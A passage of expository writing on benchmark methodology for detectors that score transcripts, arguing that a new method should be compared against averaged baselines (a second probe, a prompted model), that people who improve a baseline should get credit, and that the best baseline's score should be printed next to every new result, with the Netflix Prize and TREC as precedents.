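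Suppose the probe scores 0.90 alone and 0.94 when averaged with the new method. Averaging almost any two decent detectors can help by cancelling out some of their errors, so the researcher should also average the probe with a second, separately trained probe, and with the prompted model. If those pairs score 0.905 and 0.94 respectively, the new method adds something to the probe, but no more than the prompted model does. To show that it catches something both miss, it would have to raise the combined score of the probe and the prompted model. A detector that did so would be valuable even if it scored only 0.85 alone.

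Finally, the benchmark should give people credit for improving a baseline. Suppose another researcher writes a better prompt that raises the prompted model's score from 0.88 to 0.92, above both the probe and the new detector. She would probably struggle to publish a paper about it, but the benchmark's makers could rerun the prompt on fresh transcripts, list the result under her name, and make it the new baseline. The Netflix Prize rewarded improvements to old methods in much the same way.

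The scoring program should also print the best baseline's current score next to every new result. TREC's organizers recorded the best score for each collection, but as Kharazmi and colleagues note, few researchers or reviewers paid enough attention to it.
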